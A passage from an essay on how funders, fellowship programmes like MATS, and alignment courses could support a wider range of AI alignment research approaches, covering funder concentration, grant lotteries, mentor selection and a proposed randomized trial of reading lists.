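Support for marginalized scholars is probably the cheapest of the three measures, and Wu and O'Connor think it would be right even if it didn't increase diversity of practice. In the models, a marginalized group can also be a discipline whose work the mainstream undervalues, so the argument also applies to some of the people PIBBSS recruits. There is no evidence yet on whether such support changes the range of approaches in alignment.

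### Funders that coordinate topics

Wu and O'Connor suggest that funders give most of their money to the most promising theories and set aside smaller sums for others. This is easier where one funder dominates, as in alignment. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) estimates that Coefficient Giving gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025, out of roughly $550 million from all the funders it lists. The effective number of funders was therefore about 1.8, and under the bulletin's forecasts it would rise to about 2.7 in 2026, mainly because Longview Philanthropy and the OpenAI Foundation are likely to give much more. The bulletin's figures are partly guesses and may count some money twice.

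A dominant funder can notice a gap and fill it, but if it misjudges an approach, other funders may not have enough money to make up for the mistake.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million for technical research in 21 areas. It starred eight as favourites, including control evaluations and experiments on models that pretend to be aligned. It set a high bar for three others and advised applicants who had a choice to avoid them. These were language models built to be easier to understand, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new ideas for aligning superintelligence. Agent foundations was not listed, although applicants could propose work in unlisted areas.

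Coefficient Giving said the list of research areas was biased towards those its evaluators knew. It also thought that perhaps no current approach would be enough for superintelligence, which is a reason to fund new ones. A high bar for new approaches may still be sensible if most proposals for them are poor. But counting the areas in a call makes the call look more open to unusual research than it is.

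The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) sought proposals more widely through the Alignment Project, an international fund launched in July 2025. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, from a total of £27 million. The projects draw on fields such as mathematics, economics and cognitive science. In one, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules, incentives and control over an AI system's memory could shape its behaviour. With these grants, established professors can start alignment research without first taking a course.

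It is too early to judge the projects' results, and the fund may not continue in the same form. UK AISI had planned to open another round in summer 2026, but *The Alignment Project* now calls a similar programme unlikely that year. The fund has opened only once, so a researcher who needs five years for an unusual idea can't rely on it.

Some of the people who ran the Alignment Project have since founded Resolution, a research organisation that wants more rigorous evidence that alignment methods work. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports a $160 million grant to Resolution, which is the funder's largest for AI safety and more than four times the Alignment Project's total. Reed (2026), who interviewed Resolution's chief scientist, describes its plan as "a portfolio of neglected research bets". The grant could add much variety, but one organisation's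 leaders will choose the bets, and they are more likely to share a mistake than 60 separate teams are.

Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2026, compared with $351 million in 2025. It has also simplified approval, so a typical grant needs active sign-off from only one person besides the lead investigator. This could help unusual proposals. Suppose each grantmaker independently likes 80 percent of standard proposals and 30 percent of unusual ones. If two people must agree, 64 percent of standard proposals and 9 percent of unusual ones succeed. If four must agree, the figures are 41 percent and less than 1 percent. However, with fewer approvals, fewer people check each grant for serious problems.

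Coefficient Giving closed its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance in January 2026 so that staff could spend more time looking for gaps themselves. This is close to the coordination that Wu and O'Connor recommend, but staff can't fill a gap they haven't noticed. They are also short of time. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* attributes the delay in spending most of the new money to there being so few advisers.

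Smaller funders can add variety cheaply. The *AI safety funder bulletin* counts 234 grants in 2025 by Manifund, a platform where individual donors' representatives decide independently, and 226 by Coefficient Giving. Manifund spent about $6 million on its grants. The bulletin doesn't break them down by research approach, so it can't show whether independent decisions led to more varied research.

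### Long grants and lotteries

Short grants favour research that gives quick results. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso (2011) compared two groups of accomplished biomedical researchers in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute supported one group for five years at a time, gave them great freedom and tolerated early failure. The other group had government grants with shorter review cycles and less flexible goals. The institute's researchers published highly cited papers at a much higher rate and moved into new topics more often, but also had more flops. The institute had picked them for their promise, and the study's adjustment for their earlier records may not have removed all of that advantage.

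In the earlier example of an easy and a hard problem, three short grants in a row left about 26 of the 100 newcomers on the easy problem and 3 on the hard one. If funders instead gave everyone a single grant three times as long and applied the same test only at the end, 40 people would remain on the easy problem and 20 on the hard one, and the effective number of approaches would be 1.8 instead of 1.25. But the funders would pay for 300 grant periods instead of 200, and much of the extra money would go to people making no progress.

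Many alignment grants are much shorter than five years. In its 2025 call, Coefficient Giving expected single projects to last six months to two years. Some established organisations get longer support. For example, Coefficient Giving's staff recommended a three-year renewal for the research group Epoch AI. A newcomer with an unusual idea probably needs long-term support more than an established organisation does, but has less of a record to justify it.

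Funders can also choose partly by lottery. In the version Wu and O'Connor describe, reviewers reject the clearly weak proposals, perhaps accept the very best, and draw lots among the rest. Suppose 100 proposals reach the draw, 10 of them unusual, and there is money for 30. If reviewers instead ranked the proposals and put every unusual one below the standard ones, they would fund none of the 10. A lottery would fund three of them on average, with only about a 2 percent chance of funding none. Funders could also weight the lottery so that proposals with better scores have a higher chance.

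Evidence on real lotteries mostly concerns applicants' reactions and backgrounds. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery for its Explorer Grants since 2013, and in a survey published in 2020, 63 percent of the applicants who replied found the lottery acceptable. The British Academy began using a partial lottery for small grants in 2022 and later reported more applications and a wider range of applicants. Neither result shows that the research became more varied or better. A lottery also can't help people who never apply, or those whose ideas reviewers reject as too strange before the draw.

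### How MATS chooses its mentors

MATS decides which approaches its fellows can work on mainly by choosing mentors. For winter 2024–25, 87 would-be mentors together wanted 223 fellows, but MATS had about 80 places. It asked 12 advisors to score the mentors from 1 to 10. It generally accepted mentors with an average of 7 or more, and chose some of those between 5 and 7 to make the research more diverse and to counter any bias among the advisors. For neglected areas, it paid special attention to advisors who specialised in them.

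MATS had invited about 30 people, and 12 were available as advisors. Six of them worked on control or related testing, six on interpretability and one on agent foundations. Many worked in several areas.

Averaging scores works against proposals that divide reviewers. A typical application had four reviewers. If the agent foundations specialist gave a mentor 10 and the other three gave 5, the average would be 6.25, and the mentor would get in only if MATS used its discretion. If the other three gave 3, the average would be 4.75, below even the lower band. Accepting anyone with one very high score would protect such mentors better, but it would also let one mistaken advisor fill places that could have gone to other mentors.

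MATS accepted 6 of 15 mentor applicants in its agency track, which includes agent foundations, and 7 of 24 in interpretability, compared with 11 of 18 in oversight and control. It didn't publish how many of those accepted came from the lower band, so the effect of the diversity rule is unknown. MATS could learn more by selecting mentors from that band by lottery and tracking the research of both those selected and those not selected. One cohort would be too small for a clear answer, but several might be enough.

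MATS at first kept the advisors' names private. One reader asked for a list of names, objecting that general facts, such as how many advisors were interested in control, gave outsiders little basis for trusting the choices. MATS replied that anonymity protects honest assessments, as in academic peer review. The reader pointed out that anonymous peer review is fairly recent in the history of science, and suggested letting advisors choose. MATS later named 10 of the 12, along with five it had added for summer 2025. Those five included Ben Garfinkel, who had criticised the classic arguments for a sudden jump in AI ability, and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had contributed to Refine. Outsiders can use the names to check whose judgement shapes the programme, while the individual scores stay private.

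### Changes to the courses

Course organisers have several options that don't depend on funders or mentors. They have tried some of these, but none of the evidence comes from comparing what graduates of different alignment courses went on to research.

| Safeguard | Use in alignment courses | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Offer rival syllabuses | Several exist, but some groups copy BlueDot's | Models and experiments on separated groups |
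| Have participants write down their own view before reading | No known example | Experiment on writing stories with ChatGPT |
| List what the course leaves out | BlueDot, for its 2024 course | Experiment with preschoolers and a toy |
| Assign the best critics | BlueDot, on interpretability | Simulation of researchers who share evidence |
| Revise the course from graduates' dissent | No known example | March's model |

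Rival syllabuses help only if their errors differ. In the earlier example of 600 researchers, the error they all shared had a variance of 1, and their average opinion had a variance of 1.015. If half of them took an equally good course with independent errors, the variance of the average opinion would fall to 0.515. It wouldn't fall if the other course was a copy. It also wouldn't fall if the other course's shared error had a variance of 3, because the larger error would cancel out the benefit of independence. So a rival course can be somewhat worse than BlueDot's and still improve the field's judgement, as long as it isn't much worse.

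Before the first reading, participants could spend 20 minutes writing down how they would try to make an AI system safe, and return to their answer at the end of the course. Many of these answers will be naive, and some people may become attached to a bad one. But the organisers would have a record of what participants thought before the course.

Organisers should include a list of the approaches the curriculum omits in a session, since few participants open optional pages. Two sentences on each approach, with the name of someone who works on it, would be enough for the few people who might want to pursue it. Organisers could also explain why they left each one out.

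Including critics takes more time, since a good critical article might need half an hour of a two-hour session. Criticism is most useful against the approaches that take up most of the syllabus, because newcomers will hear plenty of doubts about the smaller ones anyway. The critic should also suggest what to do instead.

Revising the curriculum in response to dissent would require different feedback from what BlueDot already collects. Organisers could ask participants a year or two after the course which of its claims they now think are wrong, and why, instead of asking at the end which readings they liked. People who left the field would be the hardest to reach and might disagree most. Organisers would also have to judge which reasons are good.

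### A randomized trial of two reading lists

Organisers could test whether a syllabus affects what people research by randomly assigning applicants to one of two reading lists. Both lists should be good and take equally long to read. One could be the standard list, and the other could replace some of its readings on popular approaches with readings on unusual ones. A year later, someone would record each person's research area, using categories fixed in advance and without knowing which list that person had read. Nobody knows which list is better, so the trial wouldn't knowingly give anyone a worse course.

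Suppose that the standard list leads 40 percent of people to work on interpretability and the broader one leads 30 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

people, where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. With 0.4 and 0.3, n is about 350. This is the number whose research area someone has recorded, not the number who start. If organisers could trace only 60 percent of participants, they would need to enrol about 590 per group.

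Dropout can bias the comparison as well as shrink the sample. Participants who dislike the standard approaches may drop out of one group more than the other, and those who remain in each group would then differ for reasons other than what they had learned. Organisers should therefore try to trace everyone they assigned to a list, including those who never finished the course.

Many participants will also not become alignment researchers. In BlueDot's 2022 intake, about 36 percent worked on AI safety two years later. Comparing only the people who enter the field would be misleading if one list persuaded more participants to enter. The safer method is to count all participants and treat not working in the field as one possible outcome. The shares in interpretability would then be about 14.4 and 10.8 percent of all participants, and the trial would need around 1,330 people per group. A provider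 as large as BlueDot could reach that number over several rounds.

A trial with work on heterodox directions as its main outcome would also have to be large, with about 770 traced people per group to detect a rise from 1 to 3 percent in the share who work on one. A cheaper first trial could ask participants at the end of the course which approach they would most like to pursue. The answers would come sooner and from more people, though participants' preferences may change during their first job search.

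Participants who read different lists might swap readings or meet in the same fellowship, which would make the difference between the groups harder to detect. If this contact removed a third of the difference, the trial would need 2.25 times as many people, or about 790 per group instead of 350. Organisers can reduce the problem by giving everyone in a discussion group the same list. But members of a discussion group influence each other, so eight people in one group provide less evidence than eight who never meet. If their outcomes had a correlation of 0.05, the trial would need 35 percent more people.

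Even the results of a well-run trial could be misleading about the field as a whole. If fellowships have a fixed number of places in interpretability, fewer applicants from one group may leave more places for the other. Organisers could learn something about this effect by recording where participants applied and which offers they turned down. A trial of one or two years would also miss graduates' later influence as mentors and funders.
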